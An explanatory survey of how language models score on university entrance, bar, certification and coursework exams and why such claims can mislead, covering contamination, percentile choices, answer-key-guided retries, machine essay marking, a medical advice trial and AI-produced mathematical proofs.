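A more serious problem is that the models may have looked up some of the answers, because the researchers used all four through the search service Perplexity and did not switch off its web search. The paper also does not compare the models with human candidates, so it is unclear how many of the models would have won a doctoral place.

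### National entrance tests in 2026

Newspapers have tested models on university entrance exams soon after students sat them. These tests are useful because the questions are new, but their design is informal.

The most thorough of these tests used the gaokao, China's national university entrance examination, which is marked out of 750. *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, covers eight models that took the June 2026 papers. Each model had one attempt at every question, with the same prompt and the highest reasoning setting. Two experienced teachers independently marked the essays and other long answers without knowing which model had written them.

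On the physics track, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, from the Chinese company iFlytek, tied for first place with 708 marks. Guangdong province hides the exact scores of its top candidates, and the newspaper put both models in that group. On the history track, only Spark X2 reached 700.

The newspaper did not have official copies of all the papers, so it pieced the questions together from several versions circulating online. It warns that they may not match the real ones exactly. It also replaced Guangdong's geography paper with one from Shandong province, but this substitution doesn't affect the physics-track score of 708, which covers Chinese, mathematics, English, physics, chemistry and biology.

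The models lost marks mainly on the Chinese essay and the last mathematics questions. The best essay got 57 out of 60, losing one mark for its length and two for a weak ending and an ordinary central idea. The worst got 53, partly because its examples of heroism, from epidemics and disaster relief, were stock and lacked detail. In the last mathematics questions, some models skipped steps in a long argument or used methods beyond the school syllabus. Spark X2 got 15 out of 17 on one question after using a symbol from university mathematics.

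The test of South Korea's entrance papers in November 2026 was simpler. Jung, a reporter at The Korea Times, gave three AI services all 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions, and checked the answers against the official key. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 right. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right, missed one geometry question, and left two blank because it could not read a chart or graph. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics.

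ChatGPT's low mathematics score mostly reflects questions that it did not finish. It answered 32 questions correctly and two incorrectly, and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. The score is weak evidence of what OpenAI's best models can do.

Jung points out that this was not a controlled comparison, because the services had different settings and tools and the timings were rough. Claude reported checking its answers to two probability questions with a program that listed every possible case, which no student in the exam hall could do. The test also left out English listening and the other subjects.

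### Which questions models passed first, and where they still lose marks

Models first got high marks in subjects that depend mainly on knowledge found in many textbooks. GPT-3.5 earned the top AP grade in art history, environmental science and psychology while failing calculus. In its law essays, ChatGPT was likewise better at stating rules than at applying them to a new set of facts.

Models' calculation improved later than their other skills, but it improved the most. In the winter of 2022–23, ChatGPT was guessing at tax calculations. A few months later, GPT-4 did well in AP Calculus but scored only 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest. That is about what random guessing would get. By 2026 the best models made few mistakes on school-level mathematics. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a likely reason.

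The results for essays are less consistent. GPT-4 did well in history and badly in English, while the AI scripts at the University of Reading scored higher than the average psychology student's. By 2026, models' gaokao essays lost only three to seven marks out of 60. Part of this variation must come from the markers, who used different standards and did not always mark blind, so the essay scores are a less reliable measure of progress than the mathematics scores.

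Models were still clearly weak at reading diagrams in the Iranian test of October 2025, and a year later Perplexity left two questions blank in the Korean test because of diagrams. The strongest models are improving, since Claude Opus 5.5 converted the Korean exam papers into images and read every graph correctly.

Models also lose marks because they lack information about what a particular examiner expects. For example, they write essays that are too long, use methods from outside the syllabus or miss court decisions made after their training. Giving a model more information doesn't always help. On one Maryland exam, o3 did slightly worse when it also had the professor's 70,000 words of class notes.

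## How far can the reported exam scores be trusted?

Some well-known exam results have held up to scrutiny much better than others. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but it probably ranked nearer the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers than the 90th percentile OpenAI reported. A claim that it could solve every problem in a set of MIT degree courses was discredited within days. Scores can be misleading because models have seen the questions before, because the human comparison group is weak, or because of how researchers prompt the models and mark the answers.

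### Questions the model has seen before

Many exam papers are on the web with their answers, so a model's pretraining data may include them. Researchers call this contamination. To detect it, they often search the training text for a run of, say, 50 characters from each test question. A run that long rarely appears twice by chance, so a match means the question was probably in the training data.

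OpenAI checked whether the exam problems appeared in GPT-4's training data and found that a minority did. It scored each exam with and without those problems and reported the lower score. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and the search finds 20 of them in the training data. The model gets 18 of those 20 right, and 56 of the other 80. It scores 74% on the whole exam and 70% without the 20 questions, so the developer reports 70%.

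This rule is sensible, but it depends on the search finding every question that was in the training data. The search looks for matching runs of characters, so it misses paraphrases and usually misses translations. If another 20 questions in the example were in the training data in different words, and the model got 18 of these right too, it solved only 38 of the 60 questions that were really new to it, or 63%. The search for GPT-3's arithmetic problems had the same weakness. GPT-4 translated the Tel Aviv computer science exams from Hebrew, so a search for the English wording would miss a Hebrew original.

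OpenAI believes that its exam results are representative. Outsiders can't repeat the search, because the company has not published GPT-4's training data.

Practice on similar questions is a milder problem. GSM8K, a school mathematics test, comes with a training set of practice problems, and OpenAI deliberately included part of it in GPT-4's pretraining data. GPT-4 then scored 92.0% on the test. Students also work through past papers, but this practice makes the score a weaker guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-Bench had got into the training data by accident, and it left that benchmark out of its results.

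The best protection against memorized answers is a new exam, such as the 2026 Chinese and South Korean entrance exams. The best models got nearly full marks on those, so memory of old exams is a poor explanation for the strongest recent results. A new exam gives no protection if the model can search the web after the answers are published, so testers also have to control which tools it uses.

### Changing the wording

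Researchers who have only old exam papers can alter the questions. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (Ul Haq and Cabot, 2026) tested 60 models on 30 sample exams from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers. The exams had a total of 1,171 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 65%. An August 2025 version of GPT-5 and a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash were the two models that passed every exam.

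The papers are freely available online, so both models could have learned the answers. Ul Haq and Cabot therefore took 87 questions that each model had answered correctly and changed them in six ways:

- They replaced words with synonyms, so that "Which of the following statements is true for feature phones?" became "Which of the given claims is true for feature phones?"
- They added one irrelevant but harmless sentence.
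- They added several such sentences.
- They changed the order of the options.
- They added irrelevant options.
- They replaced all the options with irrelevant ones and added "none of the above", which became the right answer.

A certified software tester checked that the changes had kept each question's meaning. GPT-5 answered 93.6% of the 515 changed questions correctly, and Gemini 91.5%. "None of the above" caused 12 of GPT-5's 33 errors, while synonyms caused three.

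These results rule out the crudest kind of memorising, in which a model has stored only the letter of the correct answer to a question. They are weaker evidence against other kinds. Replacing "statements" with "claims" leaves most of a question intact, and a model that has stored the text of the right answer can still find it when the options are reordered.

The drop from 100% is also hard to interpret. Both models started at 100% only because Ul Haq and Cabot chose questions the models had answered correctly. Some of those answers must have been lucky, and a model may miss such a question the second time even with the same wording. Asking the unchanged questions again would show how much of the drop comes from luck.

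Even a small drop in score could turn a pass into a fail. GPT-5's lowest score on any paper was 66.2%. If it lost 6.4% of its correct answers on that paper because the questions were reworded, it would score 62% and fail. Rewording might also turn some wrong answers into right ones, but the experiment left out questions that were originally answered wrongly.

### The 90th percentile on the bar examination

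A percentile depends on who else took the exam. OpenAI put GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 at about the 90th percentile. It gave sources for other exams but not for this one, and the organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles. The figure probably comes from a chart for the February 2019 sitting in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. A later re-analysis placed GPT-4's score in three more suitable groups:

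| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| All July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

Replacing the February chart with one for July, when most people take the exam for the first time, lowers GPT-4's rank the most. But about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeating the exam, and they average 16 points less than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Excluding them lowers GPT-4's rank further.

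There is no public chart for first-timers alone, so the re-analysis built a bell curve. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The exam's organisers scale the essay half to match, so the average total is about 287.6. The spread of the curve comes from the pass rate in New York, and the resulting percentile implies a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4's distance above the average is then:

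$$\frac{298 - 287.6}{34} \approx 0.31 \text{ standard deviations}$$

On a bell curve, 62% of people score below that point.

The last step is to compare GPT-4 only with people who passed. Most states that use the exam require 270 points, and on the same curve about 30 of every 100 first-time takers score below that. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including those 30, so it outscored 32 of the 70 who passed, or 46%. That puts it slightly below the middle of the people who qualify as lawyers.

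GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, well above the first-time takers' average, but 140 on the essay half, slightly below theirs. Among candidates who passed, its essays rank near the bottom. That ranking is approximate because the re-analysis counted an essay score of 135 as a pass, while real candidates can make up for weak essays with good multiple-choice answers.

The essay score is uncertain. Lawyers on the team that ran the test marked the essays without an official marking scheme or the training that bar examiners receive. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers published by Maryland, but the exact scores of those answers are not public. The first marking was not blind, although independent lawyers who later marked blinded samples gave the same scores or higher. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would rank at the 24th percentile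 of first-time test takers instead of the 42nd.

None of this overturns GPT-4's pass. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so the essay marking would have to be badly wrong to turn the pass into a fail. The re-analysis also reproduced the multiple-choice result, with 75.6% of answers right over 50 runs, compared with 75.7% originally. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 remains large too, because GPT-3.5's score falls to about the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers.

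### How much a prompt can add

The same re-analysis measured how much the prompt alone can change a bar score. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when told only to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt mentioned the bar exam, set out the form of the answer and included solved examples. These results are about 150 and 164 on the exam's own scale, or the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time test-takers. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, made no clear difference.

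Using a good prompt is fair, since human candidates also prepare for the format of an exam. But researchers should choose the prompt before they see the results, as OpenAI did for most of its multiple-choice exams. If they try many prompts on the same exam and report the best score, some of the gain will be luck.

### The claim about the MIT curriculum

The most serious failure came from using the answer key to guide the model. Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,550 questions and parts of questions from 30 MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They tested GPT-4 on 288 of them, chosen at random from those with a known solution and no image, and reported that it solved all 288.

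GPT-4 attempted the questions in rounds and marked the answers after each round by comparing them with the known solutions. An answer with full marks was final, and every other question went on to the next round.

| What the round added | Solved so far |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only the question | 90% |
| Three similar questions with their solutions | 93% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95% |
| Criticism and revision of its own answer | 97% |
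| Answering in the role of suitable experts | 100% |

GPT-4 could retry only the questions that the solutions showed it had got wrong. Students sitting an exam aren't told which of their answers are wrong. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions gets 25% right on average. If they had up to five independent attempts at each question, and a marker told them when they were right, they would average 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

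The total also can't go down, because the later methods were never tried on questions GPT-4 had already solved, where they might have led it to a wrong answer. The table therefore doesn't show that any of these methods would improve GPT-4's score on a whole exam. To find out, the team would have had to apply each method to all 288 questions.

Retrying also magnifies marking errors. If the marker gives full marks to one in ten wrong answers, about 41% of the questions the model can't solve would count as solved after five rounds.

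Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, found further problems within hours of reading the paper. The prompts in the second round included the most similar questions in the collection as solved examples, and some were so close to the test question that their solutions revealed its answer. Wccftech (2023) reports that the students also found ten questions that nobody could solve as written, so a perfect score should have been impossible.

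The students then repeated the first round and checked the answers by hand, with help from outside experts. Of the first 96 answers they graded, about 58% were right, 32% were wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly right. Zhang and colleagues had reported 90% for that round. Neither retries nor leaked examples can explain this gap, because the first round had none. Generous marking by GPT-4 is one likely cause. Another is a programming error that, according to Wccftech, mixed up parts of the prompt and produced confused answers. The students' figure was preliminary, since they had graded only a third of the test set and had not yet double-checked the grades.

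Three MIT professors who were among the paper's authors disowned it nine days after it appeared. They said that a co-author had heard of problems that needed correcting, then posted the paper without the consent of many of the others. Their statement ended by saying that GPT-4 "cannot get an MIT degree." One of the professors also said the team lacked the instructors' permission to use the course material, according to a Chronicle of Higher Education report cited in iSchools' *News Feature* (2023).

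A first-attempt score of around 58% on MIT coursework would still have been a good result in 2023. It is also closer to other researchers' results from the time, such as language models passing many core courses at EPFL in Lausanne.

### Can a model mark essays?

GPT-4 had a worked solution to compare each answer with, but a model marking an essay has to judge its quality. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested how well models do this on 761 psychology assignments written by students at three British universities. Academics had already marked the work as part of the degree.

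The three markers were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, and the team used its most accurate prompt for the rest. The team measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In essence, the calculation is:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between human and machine marks}}{\text{average squared gap if the marks were paired at random}}$$

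Suppose a human gives three essays 50, 60 and 70, and a machine gives them 58, 60 and 62. The average squared gap is 42.7, while random pairing would give 69.3, so κ is 0.38. The machine puts the essays in the same order as the human, but κ is low because the machine's marks are too close together.

Real machine marks had this fault and also got the order partly wrong. The table gives the best agreement that any model or combination of models reached, and the average error of a combined mark from all three:

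| University | Assignments in the test | Best agreement (κ) | Average error (marks out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 5.2 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.345 | 8.3 |

When human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. The models marked assignments about 12 points too high when academics had given them less than 50, and about 12 points too low when academics had given them a first-class mark of 70 or more. Marks in the low 60s were nearly right. The models could therefore look accurate on average while misgrading the best and worst assignments.

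Some of this compression is to be expected, because a model that can't tell how good an essay is can keep its average error low by giving a mark near the middle. Human marks also contain noise that no machine could predict. Earlier studies found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between two human markers on compulsory psychology courses. The best single model reached 0.67 at Cambridge, within that range, but only 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. Corsi and colleagues had only one official mark for each assignment, so they could not measure how much their own human markers would have disagreed.

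Using several models helped little, because they made similar mistakes. All three models' marks were too high, or all three too low, for 63% of the assignments. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened for about 19%. Rescaling the marks to match the wider spread of human marks didn't solve the problem either, because it enlarged the errors on individual essays. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria improved none of them and made Gemini's marking clearly worse.

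The differences between universities are harder to explain. Cambridge had many marks in the 60s, where the models do best, but this accounts for only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. The models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan even on essays with similar human marks. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or the way the academics mark. A university therefore can't assume a machine marker that works elsewhere will work on its own essays.

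Machine marks also depended more than human marks on the surface of the writing. Measures such as vocabulary, length and sentence structure, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks but 11.1% in the human ones. Work with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models, but there was no detectable link between sentence complexity and the academics' marks.

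The study covers one subject, and it gave the models no marked examples, which might have improved their marking. It also didn't include answers written by AI, so it can't show whether machine markers favour them. But it gives good reason to distrust a narrow pass that rests on machine-marked essays. Machine markers may give fluent writing too much credit, and a marker that pulls low marks towards the middle can turn a fail into a pass.

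### A checklist for exam claims

A reader can test most exam claims with a few questions. This table applies them to the headline from the certification study, that two language models passed all 30 exams:

| Question | Answer for the certification result |
|---|---|
| Could the model have seen the questions? | Yes, the papers are public. The reworded questions rule out only simple memorising. |
| Was it the whole exam? | No, the test left out the essay questions in the expert-level exams. |
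| Did the answer key guide any retries? | No. GPT-5 took each paper three times, and the reported score is the average. |
| Who marked the answers? | A program marked them against the official key, with half marks for half-right answers. |
| Who were the human candidates? | There were none, only a pass mark of 65%. |
| How narrow was the result? | Very narrow on some papers. |

All 60 models missed the same 15 questions, and the answer key is debatable for some of them. One question asks for a typical input device that is guaranteed to work with gaming devices, and the key accepts a touch screen but not a joystick.

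The narrow margins matter more. On the exam about testing gambling software, the August version of GPT-5 passed with 67.5%. A later version with only minor changes scored 64.2% and failed, so it passed 29 exams instead of 30. On a 40-question exam, those scores are little more than one question apart. The newer GPT-5.2 passed only 27 exams. These results are good evidence that leading models can answer most multiple-choice questions about software testing, but passing all 30 exams was partly luck.

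## What does passing an examination show about a model's ability?

A valid exam score shows that a model can answer other questions of the same kind. Examiners usually want to know something broader, such as whether a candidate is ready to practise medicine, and a score is much weaker evidence of that for a model than for a person. High scores have been a poor guide to how useful models are in medicine and office work, but in mathematics models have solved problems that no examiner could have set.

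### Construct validity

Testing specialists call the ability a test is meant to measure the test's construct. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect that ability and not something else. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that a score means nothing by itself and matters only for the conclusions people can draw from it.

A medical licensing exam samples a tiny part of a doctor's work. This is usually enough, because people who know enough medicine to pass can nearly always do many other things. Examiners don't need to check that they can hold a conversation, see that a patient is frightened, or realise that they have misheard a number.

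How much a pass shows depends on how many candidates would pass without the ability. Suppose that 60% of candidates are competent, and that 95% of the competent ones pass but only 20% of the others. The probability that someone who passes is competent is then:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.20} = 0.88$$

If 90% of the incompetent candidates could pass by recall alone, the probability that a passing candidate is competent would be 61%, hardly more than the 60% an examiner could have assumed without holding an exam.

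Language models can recall far more than any person, so a right answer is weaker evidence that they worked it out than it would be for a student. Their skills are also uneven. GPT-4 did well in AP Calculus but did no better than guessing on a mathematics contest for younger pupils. Models also make mistakes that few students would make. In a trial at the University of Oxford, a chatbot told someone in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number, and in the same conversation recommended the Australian emergency number.

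Other assumptions still hold. If a model correctly answers 90% of a random sample of new questions on a syllabus, it will probably get about 90% of the rest right, because sampling works the same way for any candidate. A model, like a person, also has to work through the intermediate steps of a long problem when the numbers are new. Exam results are a more doubtful guide to how well a model would do other kinds of work.

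### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued soon after GPT-4's release that professional exams provide very little evidence of how well a model would do in a profession. Their AI Snake Oil article, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, begins with contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming contest problems from before 5 September 2021, but none from after 12 September.

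Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument applies even if a model has never seen the exact questions. The training text contains many questions similar to any given exam question, so a model can answer with much shallower reasoning than a student needs. Bar exam questions also resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's real tasks, so training on past questions can raise a model's score without making it much more useful. Professional exams give a lot of weight to subject knowledge, which models are best at, and little to practical skills, which are hard to test in a standard form. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for people lack construct validity for machines.

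Martínez, who calculated lower percentiles for GPT-4 in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, told the New York State Bar Association that the model struggled most with the exam's essays, which are closer to what lawyers do every day. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a model would have little to draw on after a new court decision, and o3 later relied on an overruled case in its Maryland law exam.

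The claim about shallow reasoning has held up less well. It rested partly on an MBA question that Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, had reworded to fool ChatGPT. A reader who tried the same prompt on GPT-4 got the right answer every time. But better reasoning doesn't answer the rest of the objection, because even perfect reasoning about every bar exam question wouldn't show whether a model can interview a client.

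### Do scores on different tests rise together?

Exams could still be informative if models that do well on them also tend to do well at other things. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few underlying measures of ability can summarise results on many benchmarks. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both do well at tasks as different as recalling facts and robotics, which fits this pattern. Fable ranks first and Astra second in both factual knowledge and physics reasoning. Astra beats Fable at building interactive 3D scenes and scores 79 to Fable's 75 on a robotics test.

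This is a good reply to anyone who thinks benchmark scores reflect nothing but practice on benchmarks. It is a weaker reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because scores can rise together while staying at very different levels. Here are invented results for three models:

| Model | Exam | Professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% |
| B | 70% | 5% |
| C | 90% | 12% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.97, so the exam is an excellent guide to which model is best. But model C fails 88% of the professional tasks. An employer would have to test it on the job to find out whether it is good enough.

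Real models show such gaps too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks in ordinary computer programs. Far fewer people would be able to solve the mathematics problems than to do the computer tasks.

### Medical advice: the Oxford trial

The best evidence on medicine is a randomised trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The researchers gave each of 1,298 people in the UK one or two of these and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to list the conditions they might have and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling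 an ambulance.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
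|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

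Information was lost in both directions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. The models mixed good suggestions with bad ones, naming 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that participants then put in their answers, 38.7% were right, hardly better than if they had picked from the list at random. Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

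Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. But a model's score on the questions for a scenario was largely unrelated to how well people did with its help. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to get them from a patient who may not know which symptoms matter.

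When another language model replaced the participants, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results for each scenario also did not predict those of real people.

The trial has important limits. No participant was really ill, and no group spoke to a doctor for comparison. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models are now old and none was a reasoning model. Newer models may ask better questions, but only another trial with real people can show whether they do. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compares such trials to those for new medicines in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026).

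The models in the trial did well when they had all the facts, so the trial doesn't show that they lacked medical knowledge. The exams had measured that knowledge fairly, but many people took the scores to mean that the models could help a member of the public, which the exams hadn't tested.

### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on tasks from real jobs, such as writing a legal brief. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. These tasks are much closer to a job than a multiple-choice exam is, but they still come with clear instructions and the necessary files. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, one of 2026's leading models, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

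In *GDPx* (November 2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel introduced a harder test of professional work. They think GDPval was wrong to choose its fields by their share of the economy, because they expect AI to earn most of its revenue in a few areas that can pay for the best models. GDPx therefore covers 11 such areas, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), an update later that month, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering.

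The benchmark has only 206 tasks, and its developers wanted them to be hard for the best models. Most office work is easier, so the low scores do not mean that models fail at 88% of it.

A smaller trial avoids that problem by using work that an organisation needed done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the index. Epoch AI is only one research organisation, its standards are demanding, and a model that falls short of them can still save its staff a lot of time. But the result matches the invented table above, in that the index can show which models are ahead without showing whether they can replace an employee.

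### Unpublished research problems

Mathematics is different because a written proof can be an exam answer and is also a large part of a mathematician's real work. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems in June 2026. The mathematicians who contributed the problems had solved them but not published the solutions, so no model could have seen them.

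Four systems each had one attempt at each of ten problems, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. Thirty specialists graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it needed at most minor corrections. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that passed.

The best entry was ProofCouncil, a program by a team led from ETH Zurich in which several chatbots check and improve ChatGPT's proofs. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved six problems, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven". The first headline is a little unfair to the models, because the organisers chose ten problems that people had already solved, and no single mathematician would be likely to solve all ten in a day.

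One problem partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about similar examples. It was a variation on a theorem about how short a strip of paper can be and still be twisted and joined into a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz had worked on the original theorem on and off for about four years. Three systems solved the new version by adapting his published proof, and some copied his labels and phrases without citing him. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature.

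The time a problem takes a person is a poor guide to whether a model can solve it. A team of mathematicians took four to five weeks to solve a problem about an equation with random noise. One system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees. But no system made much progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth had solved in about two weeks while spending only a third of his working time on it.

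First Proof repeated the test in October with ten new problems and newer models. The June scores in the table are calculated from the gains that First Proof (2026) reports. Those gains imply that ProofCouncil solved seven problems, one more than Castelvecchi counted.

| System | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's best available model, used alone | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
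| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, for about $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

Every problem in the October set was solved by at least one system. The writing was weaker than the mathematics, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

The October test also included a system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that such models were about four months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks. Yet the Kimi system solved none of the ten problems, and reviewers considered it generally less capable than OpenAI's best model from December 2025. The software around the model may be partly responsible, but this is still a clear case of models with similar benchmark scores differing greatly in ability.

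### Problems nobody had solved

In the First Proof tests, as in an exam, somebody already knew the answers. Models have also solved many problems whose answers nobody knew. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that an AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

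In October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. About 42% come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. That would be a very low mark in an exam, but it is a remarkable result on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

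Some of the most famous problems were solved soon afterwards. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

On 2 December, Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The axis is an invariant subspace, a flat part of the space that the rotation maps into itself. The problem is whether every rule of a certain well-behaved kind on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, must have an invariant subspace other than the centre point and the whole space. Claude constructed a rule that doesn't, so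 the answer is no. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof, and three separate checking programs accepted it. The result also refutes two 2023 preprints that gave the opposite answer.

These proofs avoid most of the difficulties with exams. A model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist, and the proofs are themselves real research, so nobody has to guess whether the skill carries over. They show less about the rest of a mathematician's job. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important, and they know of no concrete way to test whether AI can do so. A proof also doesn't show how well the same model would interview a patient.

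### Is scaling enough for human-level ability?

Researchers also disagree about whether language models can reach human-level ability if developers keep adding data and compute. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes the main positions in 2026.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, said before he left, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He wants systems that learn a model of the world from sights, sounds and the results of their own actions, and use it to plan. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that the age of scaling has given way to another "age of research", this time with very large computers. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, is trying to build systems that learn from experience without imitating human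 data. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a net that has some holes however densely it is woven. He wants to combine language models with explicit symbols and rules.

Others, such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, expect more from the present approach. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, says that scaled-up language models "can actually do a whole lot", and that they may be safer than systems that learn entirely from their own experience. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, but sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

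Part of this dispute is about definitions. LeCun rejects the view that scaling alone is enough, and Hassabis allows for new ideas along the way, so they could both be right. The reasoning models of 2024 already added large-scale reinforcement learning to text prediction, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as scaling.

Evidence is mixed on whether learning to predict text gives a network a model of the world. Researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later study, a transformer learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but its internal map contained impossible routes. It would have passed an exam on directions, but it might have given wrong directions if a road had closed.

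The proofs that language models produced in the autumn make it harder to maintain Cao's doubt that they can produce truly new ideas. He could reply that these proofs recombine known techniques, but most human proofs do too. To defend his doubt, he would need to say what kind of new idea would count as evidence against it.

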